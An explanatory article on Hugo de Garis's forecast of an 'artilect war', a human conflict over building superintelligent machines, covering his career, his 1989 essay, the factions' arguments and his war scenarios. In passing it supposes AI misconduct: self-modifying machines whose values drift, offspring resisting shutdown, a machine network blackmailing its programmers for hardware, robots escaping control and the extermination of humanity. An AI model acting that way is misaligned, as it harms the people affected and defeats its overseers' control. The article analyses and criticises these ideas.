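# Hugo de Garis's Artilect War and the forecast of human conflict over building superintelligence

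## Hugo de Garis and the first statement of his forecast

The artilect war is a forecast by Hugo de Garis, a retired Australian researcher in artificial intelligence (AI). De Garis expects humanity to split during the twenty-first century over whether to build machines vastly more intelligent than any human being. He expects the people who fear these machines to go to war with the people who want to build them, and billions of people to die. In his scenario, the war starts before the machines are finished, so it does not depend on the machines attacking anyone.

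De Garis calls such a machine an *artilect*, a contraction of "artificial intellect". He apparently coined the word, according to World Wide Words, a website on English vocabulary. Other writers mostly speak of superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The artilect is an extreme case of this, a machine trillions of trillions of times above the human level.

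De Garis calls people who want to build artilects *Cosmists*. They accept the risk that artilects will exterminate humanity. (Russian cosmism is an older, separate philosophical movement.) *Terrans* oppose building artilects because of that risk. *Cyborgs* hope to become artilects themselves by adding machine parts to their own brains. The groups disagree about what de Garis calls *species dominance*, the political question of whether humans or artilects should be the dominant species. In *The Artilect War*, an abstract from his years as a professor in China, he predicts that this question will dominate global politics later in the century.

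Much of the present-day writing about the dangers of advanced AI focuses on *misalignment*, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. A misaligned superintelligence would threaten even people who agreed with each other about everything, whereas fear alone could start an artilect war over machines that would have turned out harmless. De Garis describes both dangers in his earliest text on the subject, but in a different order from the one for which he later became known.

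### A career in brain building

De Garis, born in Sydney in 1947, took his first degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics. He tells his life story in a chapter of *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a draft of the book he published four years later, to persuade readers that he deserves a hearing. By 23 he wanted to leave Australia for good. The government had conscripted him for Vietnam. He found an antiwar psychiatrist who talked to him for two minutes and then told the medical board that he had a severe personality disorder. Soon afterwards he sailed to England. He tutored Cambridge undergraduates in mathematics, then moved to Brussels and worked for years in the computer industry. He got bored, and at 40 he went back to university for a doctorate in AI at the Université Libre de Bruxelles.

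De Garis moved to Japan in 1992, first for a fellowship in Tsukuba and then, from 1993, for a post at the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute (ATR) near Kyoto. In 2000 he returned to Brussels to work at Starlab, a private research laboratory that went bankrupt the following year. He taught at Utah State University until 2006 and then in China, at Wuhan and Xiamen, before retiring in late 2010.

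In the chapter, de Garis recounts campaigning in the European media in the 1980s as a "masculist", someone who wanted to free men from the duty of supporting their wives. He counts more than 150 media appearances in half a dozen countries, and writes that they taught him he could push a new ideology to the media. The next ideology he promoted was Cosmism. By the time journalists began to call about artilects, he was a practised publicist as well as an engineer, and his coinages, which in the draft also include "gigadeath" for deaths counted in billions, serve as slogans.

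### Evolving what nobody designs

De Garis specialised in *evolutionary engineering*, which means building a system by repeated mutation, testing and selection, without designing or understanding its inner workings.

De Garis simulated a network of 16 artificial neurons, each connected to itself and to all the others, which makes 16 × 16 = 256 connections. Every connection has a weight, a number between −1 and +1. A neuron multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of the connection and adds up the results. In a network of only two neurons that send out signals S1 and S2, neuron 2 receives

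w12 × S1 + w22 × S2.

With signals of 10.54 and 7.48 and weights of, say, 0.5 and −0.25, the weighted sum is 5.27 − 1.87 = 3.40. Eight binary digits are enough for one weight, so a string of 256 × 8 = 2048 zeros and ones describes the whole network of 16 neurons.

The network's task was to make a pair of stick legs walk across a computer screen, and its output signals set the angles of the legs. The procedure starts with 100 random strings. The program builds a network from each string, lets it drive the legs, and measures how far they walk in a fixed time. It deletes the strings that did badly and copies those that did well. It occasionally flips a digit in a copy, or cuts two parent strings at the same point and swaps the pieces. Most of these changes make the legs walk worse, and the next round of testing weeds them out. Occasionally a change makes the legs walk slightly further, and the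 descendants of that string gradually take over the population. After hundreds of rounds, and with what de Garis calls a few tricks, the legs walked. The engineer ends up with a working string of 2048 digits but no explanation of why it works.

De Garis evolved a small library of network modules for a simulated four-legged creature named Lizzy. One could make it walk, another could make it turn, and a third could detect a signal and switch between the two. He began to think of a large enough collection of modules as an artificial brain, but each added module slowed his computer down, and the limit was about a dozen. In the summer of 1992, an electronic engineer at George Mason University in Virginia told him about field-programmable gate arrays, chips that wire themselves according to a string of digits. De Garis saw that he could evolve circuits at electronic speed by mutating the string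 and running the evolution on the chip itself.

That idea became the CAM-Brain project at ATR. CAM stands for cellular automata machine. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules according to the states of their neighbours, and de Garis grew his neurons inside one. In 1993 he announced plans for an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. Most of his colleagues were working with tens or hundreds, and they laughed at him. The early designs had about 11,000 hand-written rules for a flat version and some 60,000 for a three-dimensional one. In 1996 a German student, Felix Gers, devised a much simpler model that would fit on a chip. Michael Korkin, an engineer at the Colorado firm Genobyte, then built the hardware to de Garis's specifications, according to the profile *Hugo de Garis* on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website.

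*An artificial brain* (de Garis and Korkin, 2001) describes the CAM-Brain Machine, which had 72 programmable chips. It could run the whole "test, select, copy, mutate" cycle for one module in about a second, growing and scoring tens of thousands of circuits. It could store up to 64,000 finished modules, which human "brain architects" were to connect into a brain for a robot kitten with 23 motors and hundreds of behaviours. De Garis and Korkin expected the kitten to be running around the laboratory in about two years. Their demonstrated results were more modest. In a software simulation, an evolved module reproduced a target pattern of zeros and ones, lagging by one to three digits wherever the pattern switched. Another followed a random curve fairly well, but only for a limited time.

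De Garis defended his record in the 2001 draft by pointing out that the machine could handle 75 million neurons, "only one order of magnitude off" his target. The figure fairly describes the machine's capacity but is little evidence of a brain, because somebody still had to evolve and connect the neurons. In the same passage, de Garis concedes that he has no artificial brain to show and that some modules did not evolve as intended or did not evolve at all. The project then ran out of money. In an interview published in *Hugo de Garis* (Nason, 2007), he says that development stopped after four machines, at $500,000 each, when his Brussels laboratory collapsed. By the time of the interview, he had a team of about ten people in China evolving modules on electronic boards that cost $1,500, for a planned brain of 10,000 modules. The following year he won a four-year grant of 3 million yuan, about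 $436,000, for this work. *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012) introduces him as the past director of Xiamen's Artificial Brain Lab and as best known for his "doomsday book".

De Garis's record of building artificial brains is poor, which hurts his credibility on machines of godlike intelligence, and he saw this problem. He answered that his forecast need not depend on his own work, because others would build an artificial brain if he failed. He was right in the sense that a forecast about what humanity will do with a technology does not depend on who builds it or how. But he had also hoped that his standing as a brain builder would lend weight to his warning, and his weak record took away most of that weight.

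De Garis never thought of stopping the research. In the 2001 draft, he describes himself as publicly a Terran, who raises the alarm, and privately a Cosmist, who would think it a tragedy if nobody ever built artilects. He writes that he had been undecided for about ten years before that. He first stated the forecast at the start of that period, and he took neither side in it.

### What others had already imagined

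Few of the forecast's individual ideas were new. In 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler published a letter, *Darwin among the Machines*, in a New Zealand newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving faster than living things and would one day hold supremacy over the world, and he called for a war to the death against them. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a learned professor convinces his countrymen that machines will supplant the human race. "Machinists" and "anti-machinists" then fight a civil war that halves the population, and the anti-machinists win. Butler was writing satire, but his two parties resemble the ones de Garis named more than a century later.

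The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism for the forecast. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, which could then design still better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The American roboticist Hans Moravec contributed an attitude close to that of the Cosmists. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, who would inherit the future and to whom people might reasonably be glad to leave it.

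De Garis used the phrase "the Ultra Intelligent Machine" in the subtitle of his first philosophical essay on artilects, but the essay's references don't include Good, Butler or Moravec, so it is hard to tell how much he took from them directly. He assumed that the machines were feasible and that people would see them coming, and he added the political question of what governments, armies and ideological movements would do in the meantime.

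### The essay of May 1989

De Garis was publishing his warnings by 1989, although accounts of him tend to place their start in the 1990s, during the CAM-Brain years. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) predicts that the question of the dominant species will govern the global politics of the twenty-first century, and he calls for a world conference on what he names the "artilect debate". The article appeared in AI Magazine's *Vol. 10 No. 2* (1989), dated 15 June. De Garis (1990) gave a longer philosophical treatment in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, published in the *Revue Internationale de Philosophie*. He noted that it was "written May 1989", though nothing else confirms the month. The printed version already describes the two factions and their military conflict. It came out while he was a doctoral student with a 16-neuron network, two years before he moved to Japan.

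De Garis starts from the connectionism of the late 1980s, the attempt to understand and imitate the brain through networks of simple neuron-like units. He expects that within one to two human generations, engineers will build brain-like computers and neurophysiologists will experiment on those computers instead of on living tissue. Engineers will then use the findings directly to build better machines.

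De Garis compares the AI researchers of his day with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s. He writes that immediately after the announcement that the uranium atom had been split, very few physicists thought hard about life in a nuclear age or about a war in which billions would die. He warns that AI researchers who rush ahead without thinking may put humanity into the same sort of trap. He adds that the comparison is imperfect because an artilect has a mind of its own, while people control an atomic bomb, which from the human point of view has the great advantage of being "totally stupid".

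Most of the essay is about that mind. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than signals between neurons. Genes fix the architecture of the human brain, but an artilect can add components and redesign itself. As it gets smarter, it redesigns itself better and faster, until it reaches a take-off point beyond which humans appear to artilects as mice appear to humans. The essay is describing Good's intelligence explosion without using the term. De Garis's own contribution is the prediction that artilects will redesign themselves through "Darwinian experiments", in which they change parts of their own structure at random and keep what works.

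De Garis argues that even a machine as clever as an artilect may have to improve itself by trial and error. Any machine is a physical object with a finite design, so at some level it has "givens", top-level structures that direct everything else and that no higher structure judges. If an artilect tries to improve those structures, it has no standard for telling whether a change is an improvement. Living things face the same problem, and evolution settles it by survival, since a change is good if its carriers last. De Garis thinks artilects may have to rely on the same test.

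He notes that the route poses problems for artilects. Survival is a meaningful concept only if death is, and an artilect might be practically immortal. If a parent artilect judges its modified offspring a failed experiment, the offspring may object to being switched off. If the offspring lives on, every experiment adds another immortal being that uses up scarce resources. He sees three ways out. Artilects can limit the number of experiments and stagnate, let new versions replace old ones, or emigrate into the cosmos in search of more resources.

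People might give an artilect a human-friendly moral code at the start, like the Three Laws of Robotics that Isaac Asimov invented for his fictional robots. De Garis regards such laws as useless for a machine that makes random changes to itself, because its "moral circuits" may change along with everything else. It may lose its sympathy for humans and, if materials run short, decide to remove the hungriest of the inferior species. He does not picture it as hating anyone. Humans kill mosquitoes and cattle without qualms, and their morality too is a product of biological evolution. Nor could people see the change coming, because understanding what a modification does to an artilect's brain would take a greater intellect than theirs.

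In present-day terms, this is a story about misalignment in which the makers get the machine's values right but the values later drift. It also reflects de Garis's own field. Twelve years later, he and Korkin promoted evolvable hardware by arguing that it produces circuits too complex for any human engineer to design. In the essay, that same complexity frightens him. But an evolutionary engineer decides from outside the process what counts as success and deletes the failures, and no outsider does this for the Darwinian artilect.

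The argument has two weaknesses. The first is that de Garis gets part of his conclusion from a definition. He accepts that engineers will build machines that show real signs of intelligence and remain totally obedient, but he does not call them artilects because, he writes, an artilect is by definition beyond human control. This leaves open whether anyone has to build the uncontrollable kind when they could build the obedient kind. The second weakness is the reliance on chance. De Garis also expects artilects to discover new principles of "intelligence theory" and restructure themselves accordingly, and a machine with a good theory of its own mind could predict what many changes would do before making them. The argument from the givens covers only the topmost structures, and even there it assumes that the artilect wants to alter its deepest standards, when by those standards it might have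 every reason to leave them alone.

De Garis turns to human politics only after all this, in a short part headed "A World Divided". He gives people 20 to 50 years to decide whether to allow artilects, which from 1989 means roughly 2009 to 2039. A ban would need a world state with the power to enforce it, which he thinks is unlikely to exist by then. Without one, military powers will argue that they cannot risk stopping, in case the other side builds smarter "soldier robots", and this pressure may keep research going until it is too late. He is not quite consistent here, because a few lines later he writes that the artilect question is itself a strong motive for founding a skeleton world government within a generation. He adds that this may be less naive than it sounds, given global telecommunications and an emerging world language.

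De Garis introduces the factions through a thought experiment. He supposes, "for the purposes of discussion", that a ban or a moratorium is in force, and asks whether it should last forever. Someone could argue that humanity has a moral duty to begin the next phase of evolution, and that failing to do so would be a crime on a cosmic scale. He imagines political factions forming around the question, comparable to the capitalists and communists who in May 1989 still faced each other across a divided Europe. The Cosmists want artilects free to evolve as they wish, and are so called because the artilects will probably leave this "provincial little planet" for the stars. He calls their opponents "Terras", a word he later changed to "Terrans", because they wish to remain dominant on Earth. He foresees a bitter ideological conflict between the two groups, "taking on a planetary and military scale".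 He does not mention cyborgs.

De Garis wrote only that one sentence about the artilect war in the 1989 essay. He does not describe who attacks first, when, or with what. In the abstract he mentions hostilities only between human beings and artilects, and in the closing summary he mentions a dilemma but not the war. His argument rests on fear of the Darwinian artilect, and the conflict between people follows from that fear. The Terras resist the Cosmists "at any cost" because they believe that humanity's survival is at stake.

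De Garis suggests a possible way to avoid the conflict. With twenty-first-century space technology, it might be feasible to ship whole populations of Cosmist scientists and technicians to a distant planet, where they could build their artilects and suffer the consequences alone. But he immediately adds that some Terran politicians may find even this too risky, since the artilects might come back and, with their superior intellects, would easily overcome any defences. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a mailing-list message about a magazine interview with de Garis, noted the likeness to Moravec, who had also suggested that machines in space would leave the Earth alone for some time. According to Finney's summary, Moravec expected this to bring only temporary stability.

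De Garis's emphasis changed within ten years. *Artilects & stuff*, a 1999 mailing-list message, quotes a summary in which he writes mostly about the quarrel between Cosmists and Terrans and describes a war "killing billions of people" as "almost inevitable" before the end of the twenty-first century. In his 1989 essay he mentions billions of deaths once, in the passage about nuclear weapons.

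## How the war is supposed to come about

De Garis expanded the one sentence about war in the 1989 essay into a book. In the 2001 draft, he gives the Cosmists and the Terrans a chapter of arguments each, then a chapter on how they come to fight. In 2008 he condensed his case into a conference paper that cites only the finished book. The camps' arguments barely change between the draft and the paper, but the course of the war changes a lot.

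De Garis writes as an advocate for both sides but does not claim to be neutral. He admits that he picked names that flatter the Cosmists because "there is power in labels."

### The Cosmists

De Garis puts the "big picture" first among the Cosmist arguments because it convinces him the most. Humans live for about 80 years on a planet orbiting one of 200 billion stars in the galaxy, which is itself one of billions. On that scale, he argues, human affairs count for nothing, and the disappearance of the species would make no difference to the universe. An artilect could leave the Earth, live forever and spend billions of years finding out how the universe works. He thinks it almost certain that civilisations elsewhere have already built artilects and given way to them. That would also explain why nobody has heard from them, since humans would interest an old artilect about as much as moss interests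 humans. But the argument also works against artilects. If size decides what matters, even an artilect as big as an asteroid matters little, because it is still a speck in a galaxy.

De Garis is more convincing on why people would fight for artilects. He dismisses the established religions as prescientific superstition, but he shares the longing behind them, which grew stronger as people close to him died. Cosmism would give scientists something to worship without requiring them to believe in miracles, because they could build the god themselves. He compares the artilect to a pyramid, which leaves a mark after its builder is dead. He expects Cosmism to energise its followers as early Islam energised the Arabs who conquered North Africa, and he cites the Crusades as an example of where such energy can lead. He thinks even killing every Cosmist would not end the movement, because the vision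 would inspire a new generation.

De Garis next argues that people will build artilects because they cannot resist their curiosity. Evolution favoured curious apes over incurious ones, which is why humans climb mountains and cross oceans. He also expects the whole world to become affluent in this century, form a world government and then get bored. Humanity will then need a new goal, and building artilects is big enough for everyone. It is strange to predict this for the same century in which he expects the worst war in history.

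De Garis likes to explain his own Cosmism with a story about bacteria. An extraterrestrial visits the Earth three billion years ago, when all life is still single-celled, and alters the DNA of every bacterium so that none can ever evolve into a many-celled creature. Plants and animals never appear, and neither do Einstein or Beethoven's Ninth. De Garis expects the reader to call this a tragedy, even though the rise of larger creatures was "no picnic" for the bacteria, which were eaten in enormous numbers. He argues that preventing artilects would be the same kind of tragedy, and that humans can no more imagine what artilects would create than a mouse can study general relativity.

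The story is persuasive because its readers are many-celled creatures, who naturally think that many-celled life was worth the sacrifice. But humans have plans, children they love and views on the matter, and the bacteria had none of these. The bacteria also survived and are still everywhere, whereas the Terrans fear extinction.

In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), a short essay for the inventor Ray Kurzweil's website, de Garis writes that never seeing the birth of the artilects would be a greater tragedy than the end of the human species. He values one true artilect at a trillion trillion trillion human beings but does not derive this number. It resembles his estimates of how much faster an artilect would process information, but processing speed is not a measure of worth, and Cosmists would need to explain why it should be.

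The last two arguments in de Garis's list do not depend on Cosmists persuading anyone, and the first of them is economic. He expects conversational computers, teaching machines and household robots, which he calls "homebots", to become the foundation of the world economy within a few decades. Households will spend as much on a homebot as they now spend on a car. Once millions of people earn their living from artificial brains, he argues, it will be very hard to stop the research. The heads of the industry will have devoted their lives to it. De Garis had met such people at the World Economic Forum in Davos, a meeting of business and political leaders, and he calls them "mountains of ego". He predicts that they will make their products as friendly as possible, avoid discussing how intelligent later models could become, and worry about public fear mainly as a threat to sales.

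De Garis expects military research to be even harder to stop because, as he argued in 1989, rival powers dare not fall behind. He now applies this argument to the United States and China, whose rivalry he expects to last another 20 to 50 years. Public pressure might end civilian research, but it would only drive military research into secrecy. Frightened researchers would resign from the weapons laboratories, which would then screen young applicants for Cosmist opinions. Cosmists from the civilian sector would also move there for protection. As public fear of artilects grew, more of the work would therefore pass to people who did not fear them. This is the best political reasoning in the chapter, and it would apply to any dangerous technology that armies want.

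Still, momentum is no reason to want artilects. A Terran could accept both predictions in full and conclude that it was time to act.

### The Terrans

The Terrans' first argument is self-defence. A jury will sympathise with someone who shoots a burglar to save the rest of the family, and de Garis expects the Terrans to extend this reasoning to the species. The possibility that artilects will be hostile is enough for them, because the only way to rule it out is never to build one. In his forecast, the Cosmists will ask how small the risk would have to be before it was acceptable, and the Terrans will be appalled by the question.

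Their refusal to bargain has a technical basis. The human brain has about a quadrillion synapses, the connections between neurons. De Garis doubts that engineers could ever design so many connections, so he thinks they will have to evolve artilects as he evolved his own circuits, without understanding the result. The Cosmists could offer to test each new model in the factory before releasing it. The Terrans will answer that once a machine reaches human intelligence, the test itself is dangerous, because the machine might suddenly become far more intelligent during it. Nobody can therefore credibly estimate the risk, and the Terrans will treat an unknown risk of extinction as unacceptable. This argument depends on the premise that evolution is the only route to an artilect. If engineers could understand a machine well enough to predict its behaviour, the two camps would have some basis for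 negotiation.

De Garis concedes that another Terran argument is less rational. Humans evolved to fear the suddenly unfamiliar, such as a snake near the baby, and a homebot that thinks almost as well as its owner will provoke the same fear. The Terrans will say it doesn't matter much whether the fear is well founded, because if several billion people live with it, their lives are worse, and that alone is a reason to stop. This argument is stronger than it looks, because the fear would do harm even if every artilect turned out to be friendly.

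The final argument is about consent. De Garis writes it as an angry speech by a Terran, who accuses the Cosmists of risking other people's lives for their own dream. The speaker rejects the faraway colony that de Garis had suggested, with some doubts, in 1989. He promises to spy on any such colony, to jail for life or execute any brain builder who exceeds the legal limit on machine intelligence, and to destroy with nuclear weapons any colony that declares independence.

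The hardest Terran argument for the Cosmists to answer is that other people haven't consented to the risk. This argument doesn't depend on an estimate of the risk or a theory of how to build a brain. The Cosmists can't answer it by appealing to the size of the universe either, because that doesn't give them the right to endanger other people's children.

### The Cyborgs

The Cyborgs want to become gods themselves, rather than watch machines do so. Some of them also propose this as a way to keep the peace, because if all human beings turned into artilects, there would be no humans left to fight each other.

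De Garis himself feels the attraction of becoming a Cyborg. In the draft he imagines making himself immortal, then 10% more intelligent so that he could enjoy string theory, then a million times more. He then notices that the added parts would swamp the original person, who would in a sense die. His reasoning thus leads him from the Cyborg's wish to Cosmism, as he concludes that he might as well build an artilect from scratch and think of it as his child.

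But he calls the peace plan naive. It would work only if all of humanity made the change at the same rate. Millions or even billions of people will refuse, and rich countries will change sooner than poor ones, so for a long time Cyborgs and unaltered humans will have to live side by side.

They will do so very badly, according to de Garis, because of how little it takes to become an artilect. He estimates that a human brain processes 10¹⁶ bits per second. A few cubic centimetres of future circuitry would contain nearly 10²⁴ atoms, each storing one bit and switching 10¹⁵ times a second:

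10²⁴ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁹ bits per second.

The original brain would then supply about one part in 10²³ of the total. Even adding a cubic millimetre, too little to alter the shape of the head, would leave the human part a tiny fraction of the whole. De Garis imagines a young mother who has such a grain added to her newborn's brain. The child looks the same, but almost none of its thinking is human any more, and in his view the mother has in effect killed her baby.

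A Terran would regard a Cyborg as an "artilect in human disguise". The disguise makes the conflict worse, because people can see a homebot and switch it off or refuse to buy it, but they can't tell by looking whether a colleague or neighbour is a Cyborg. De Garis imagines brain scans for travellers leaving the Earth, and Terrans killing on the spot any Cyborgs they detect. He expects this to drive the Cyborgs towards the Cosmists, who share their goals, although he thinks the Cyborgs' strange behaviour may also scare some Cosmists into becoming Terrans.

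### From the homebot to the asteroid

De Garis's account of the war begins with consumer products. Early conversation machines talk like small children, and their owners laugh at them. Over the following years the owners buy better and better models and begin to ask, "Just how smart will they let these machines get?" Researchers have already debated this question by then, having seen it coming for a decade or more. De Garis expects this early debate to die down if progress is slow, and the public to grow tired of repeated warnings. The timing of the war therefore depends mainly on how fast engineers make progress. He thinks that the industry will be thriving by 2020 and that the war will probably come late in the 21st century.

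As the machines approach human ability, governments set up advisory boards. Terran vigilante groups form, sabotage the companies that build artificial brains, and assassinate some of their leaders. The companies give their best researchers bodyguards. Most people still put up with the machines because they are useful and have not hurt anyone.

Then something goes wrong, though de Garis does not claim to know what. Soldier robots might get out of control, a network of machines might blackmail its programmers for more hardware, or a stock market crash might put millions of people out of work. He doubts that the first disaster will happen in a home, because the companies will test homebots thoroughly and make them physically weak, although a weak robot could still poison its owner's drink. It may take a longer series of incidents to turn the public decisively against the companies. This part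 of the forecast assumes that machines will spend years clever enough to do serious harm but not clever enough to escape human control. De Garis admits that he could be wrong about that. If the machines improved too suddenly, there would be no warning accidents and no time for a political movement.

After the incidents, the United Nations tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence, but some governments refuse. De Garis's example is Japan, which has few raw materials and might depend on selling artificial brains. If Japan obeyed the ban while South Korea or China ignored it, Japan would lose its customers to them, so it may have no choice but to resist. The countries that accept the ban may impose an economic embargo on those that do not. Inside the Terran countries, universities and laboratories dismiss known Cosmists, and the police spy on their homes. If a person can build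 an artilect in a basement, democratic governments will have to act increasingly like police states to enforce the law. The countries that refused the ban suffer further accidents, and probably every country eventually adopts a Terran policy.

De Garis presents the story up to this point as probable. He labels the rest speculation and invites readers to invent something better. He imagines what he would do as a Cosmist leader. A Cosmist state on Earth, founded as the Zionists founded Israel, would be an easy target for a nuclear attack. A hidden laboratory on Earth could not survive a single leak. So he would found a secret society and move it to an asteroid. A colony of several hundred people would be enough. They could pose as miners, or as a religious order that lives by mining, which would explain why they never come home. The society would recruit slowly, and it would secretly give candidates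 truth drugs. If the Terrans launched missiles, the distance would give the colonists time to flee to other asteroids prepared in advance.

The colonists build artilects in sealed rooms, along with a weapon that has to be small enough to hide. De Garis suggests artificial plagues that destroy human brains, or self-copying microscopic robots that eat all the plants on Earth. The work takes years, and the Terrans eventually find out. They order the colonists to surrender or be destroyed, and the colonists respond by revealing what they can do to the Earth. De Garis compares this to the balance of nuclear terror between the United States and the Soviet Union. He then asks the reader to imagine that war breaks out and billions of people die.

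One war may not end the conflict. If the Cosmists win, they might return and kill the last survivors, or ignore the Earth and carry on building. If the Terrans win, they suppress artilect research even more brutally, but after a few decades another secret society tries again, having learned from its predecessors' mistakes. De Garis calls this cycle a "merry-go-round" and expects it to continue until the Cosmists win.

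De Garis says the details do not matter much, because many routes lead to the same result. His forecast depends mostly on that claim, which he supports mainly with a gut feeling that two sides which hate each other and have equally advanced weapons will fight a major war. The Cold War is evidence against this, because the United States and the Soviet Union were bitterly opposed and had weapons that could have killed hundreds of millions of people, but did not use them on each other. De Garis thinks the passions will be stronger this time, because the survival of the whole species is at stake. But the colonists' weapon also threatens the Earth's population, so a Terran government that cares above all about human survival has a strong reason not to provoke its use.

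### The purge and the first-strike window

In the 2008 paper, de Garis drops the accident, the ban and the asteroid. The machines get smarter every year until they nearly match human beings, and Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg political parties form. The public panics. Terrans assassinate the heads of the brain-building companies and set fire to robot factories. Then, in a worldwide coup, they take over the global government, which he now thinks will probably exist by mid-century. They begin to exterminate the Cosmists and Cyborgs and plan to kill millions. The Cosmists have read the Terrans' arguments, expected the purge and built up their own forces, so they strike back at once.

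In the draft, the war is between a united Earth and a few hundred people on an asteroid, and a single weapon causes most of the deaths. In the paper, it is a civil war fought in every country. De Garis hoped in the draft that a global state with its own police force would abolish major wars, but in the paper the Terrans use world government to start one.

In the 2008 version, the Terrans know they must attack before artilects and advanced Cyborgs exist, because after that they could not win. De Garis calls the time before this deadline a window for a "first strike", while their opponents are still ordinary human beings. As more Cyborgs appear on the streets, the Terrans grow more alarmed and come closer to attacking.

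De Garis had worked out most of this reasoning in the draft. A Terran, he writes, would rather fight the Cosmists with at least a 50–50 chance of winning than fight advanced artilects with none. In the draft he also defines *climbing time* as the years between the first signs of intelligence in machines and a sharp rise in that intelligence. If the climb takes less than about five years, he argues, people will not have time to form hostile camps, and there will be no artilect war. There might still be a war between humans and artilects, which humans would certainly lose. He expects the climb to take at least ten years, probably many more, and to start no earlier than 2030. By then, he thinks, space travel should be cheap enough for the Cosmists to leave Earth in useful numbers.

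The comparison between even odds and no chance leaves out the possibility that the artilects would harm no one. De Garis tells a correspondent that the chance of extermination "may be remote". A Terran who strikes first accepts a war that will kill billions to avoid a danger that may never come. This makes sense only to someone who finds even a small risk of extinction intolerable and believes that the attack will remove it. But de Garis expects the Cosmists to keep trying until they succeed, so Terrans who took his forecast seriously could hope for a delay at best. They might still think a delay worth fighting for, but it is a much weaker reason to start a war than the survival of the species.

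### The outcomes he rejects

Near the end of the draft, de Garis lists eight ways a catastrophe might be avoided and finds none of them likely. The first is a quick Terran victory in which "only a few million" Cosmists die, a toll he does not count as a catastrophe. He rejects this outcome because he expects the Cosmists to be the first to understand what is coming and both sides to have time to arm.

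In two of the outcomes, the artilects exist but do no harm. They might surpass humans so gradually that people get used to them, and the artilects might then leave the planet. De Garis calls this "definitely" plausible. Or the Cosmists might build them in deep space, where they die out or kill each other. He rejects both outcomes because, in his view, responsible Terran leaders would never risk waiting to see what happens.

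Cosmism might also fade away if early experiments went so badly that even the Cosmists became frightened and changed sides. De Garis answers that some fanatics will always carry on, and that a few hundred gifted ones would be enough. The Cosmists might also escape into space and die there through some mistake. He thinks they would plan too carefully for that, and that the Terrans would hunt them down in any case.

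De Garis takes two outcomes more seriously. The first is that becoming a Cyborg proves so attractive that everyone does it and no Terrans remain. He finds this "harder to judge", but falls back on his view that the idea will repel millions and that a mixed population will be more frightened than either group alone. In the second, the Cosmists escape and build artilects that leave the solar system in search of greater things. He writes that this might be what really happens, but he rejects it in the end because the billions of people on Earth would have far more brainpower than the fugitives. They could build a missile that accelerates harder than a human body can stand, and it would catch any ship with people on board.

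De Garis admits that the remaining outcome is closer to science fiction. Much older artilects, too small for humans to notice, might step in and destroy the new ones to save humanity. He thinks the older ones would be more likely to help the new artilects, which they would find far more interesting than people.

De Garis's reasons for expecting a war don't fit together well. He rules out an easy Terran victory by saying that the two camps will become aware of the problem in roughly equal numbers and will both prepare for war. He rules out an escape by giving the Terrans the whole planet and such a lead in ingenuity that nobody can outrun them. If the Terrans are that strong, it is hard to see why they could not win early and easily. Elsewhere in the draft, he writes that most people will eventually take the Terran side, even though the audiences at his talks had divided about evenly.

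The list of eight outcomes also omits any in which the two camps reach an agreement. De Garis does not consider a treaty with inspections, or a permanent limit on machine intelligence that most Cosmists learn to live with, although his own story includes a ban of this kind. He would presumably answer that a few hundred fanatics could break any treaty. That depends on whether a few hundred people could secretly build a godlike machine, a technological question on which he offers only guesses. He invites readers to send him a better scenario, and writes that he might sleep better at night if it convinced him.

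### Terran in public, Cosmist in private

De Garis describes his state of mind as "schizophrenic", loosely meaning torn in two. Some nights he lies awake thinking about the grandeur of what artilects could do, then wakes hours later in a sweat from a recurring nightmare in which they kill his descendants. He would be proud to be remembered as the father of the artificial brain, but the thought of being remembered as the "father of gigadeath" horrifies him. The Nazis murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz. His wife survived because, at the age of five, she was handed to a stranger on a railway platform in Brussels, where the cattle trucks were waiting. He writes that living with the consequences taught him to some extent what genocide means.

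In his February 2001 essay, de Garis answers the question of which side he is on with "I'm both." He says a true Cosmist would keep quiet and get on with the work. He raises the alarm because he thinks humanity should be able to stop the artilects if it wants to. But he would not stop the research yet. He argues that for the next 30 years or so, artificial brains will clean houses, teach children and make the whole world richer, and will be too useful to suppress.

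This advice is hard to reconcile with his own forecast. He wants people to enjoy the machines for a few decades and then decide freely whether to go further, yet he predicts that by then the companies and armies will be almost impossible to stop. If he is right, a public that follows his advice will make its choice too late. He admits in the draft that his warning might itself bring the war closer, but replies that humanity has a better chance of surviving a war between people than an attack by artilects.

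De Garis believes that most people are as divided as he is about whether to build artilects. Many people in his audiences told him they were, and he found only a minority clearly in one camp. He expects sympathies to cover every shade between the two positions, but he thinks the question will still split people because humanity must eventually answer yes or no. This is doubtful, because people who feel the pull of both sides tend to support delays, limits and compromises, as de Garis did when he wanted to postpone the decision for decades. A war would require people with firmer views. De Garis met some after his talks, and he used to answer "You are one of the first Terrans!" when they told him that he deserved to be killed if he continued.

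De Garis says the question that tortures him most is whether he would continue his work if he knew for certain that it would lead to billions of deaths. His cold Cosmist side thinks that the universe is indifferent to humanity and that he should push ahead, but his human side finds the idea repulsive. He does not choose between them, and writes that he will have to learn to live with the dilemma.

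## The figures and assumptions behind the forecast

De Garis gets the billions of deaths in his dilemma by extending a line on a graph to the end of the century. His forecast also assumes that the machines will have godlike power, which he supports with a calculation, and that humanity will split roughly in half, which he supports with a show of hands. Finally, it assumes that both halves will have enough time to arm before the machines arrive, which he supports with an estimate of how hard it is to build a brain.

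### Counting bits

In the 2008 paper, de Garis starts with the human brain. It has about 100 billion neurons, each connected to roughly ten thousand others, and each connection carries at most about 10 bits a second:

10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ bits per second.

De Garis compares the brain's processing rate with that of the same atomic circuitry that would overwhelm a Cyborg's brain. Each atom in this circuitry stores one bit and switches in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). For a handheld device, he now rounds the rate up from 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁰ bits per second. An artilect the size of an asteroid would reach 10⁵² bits per second, 10³⁶ times the brain's rate.

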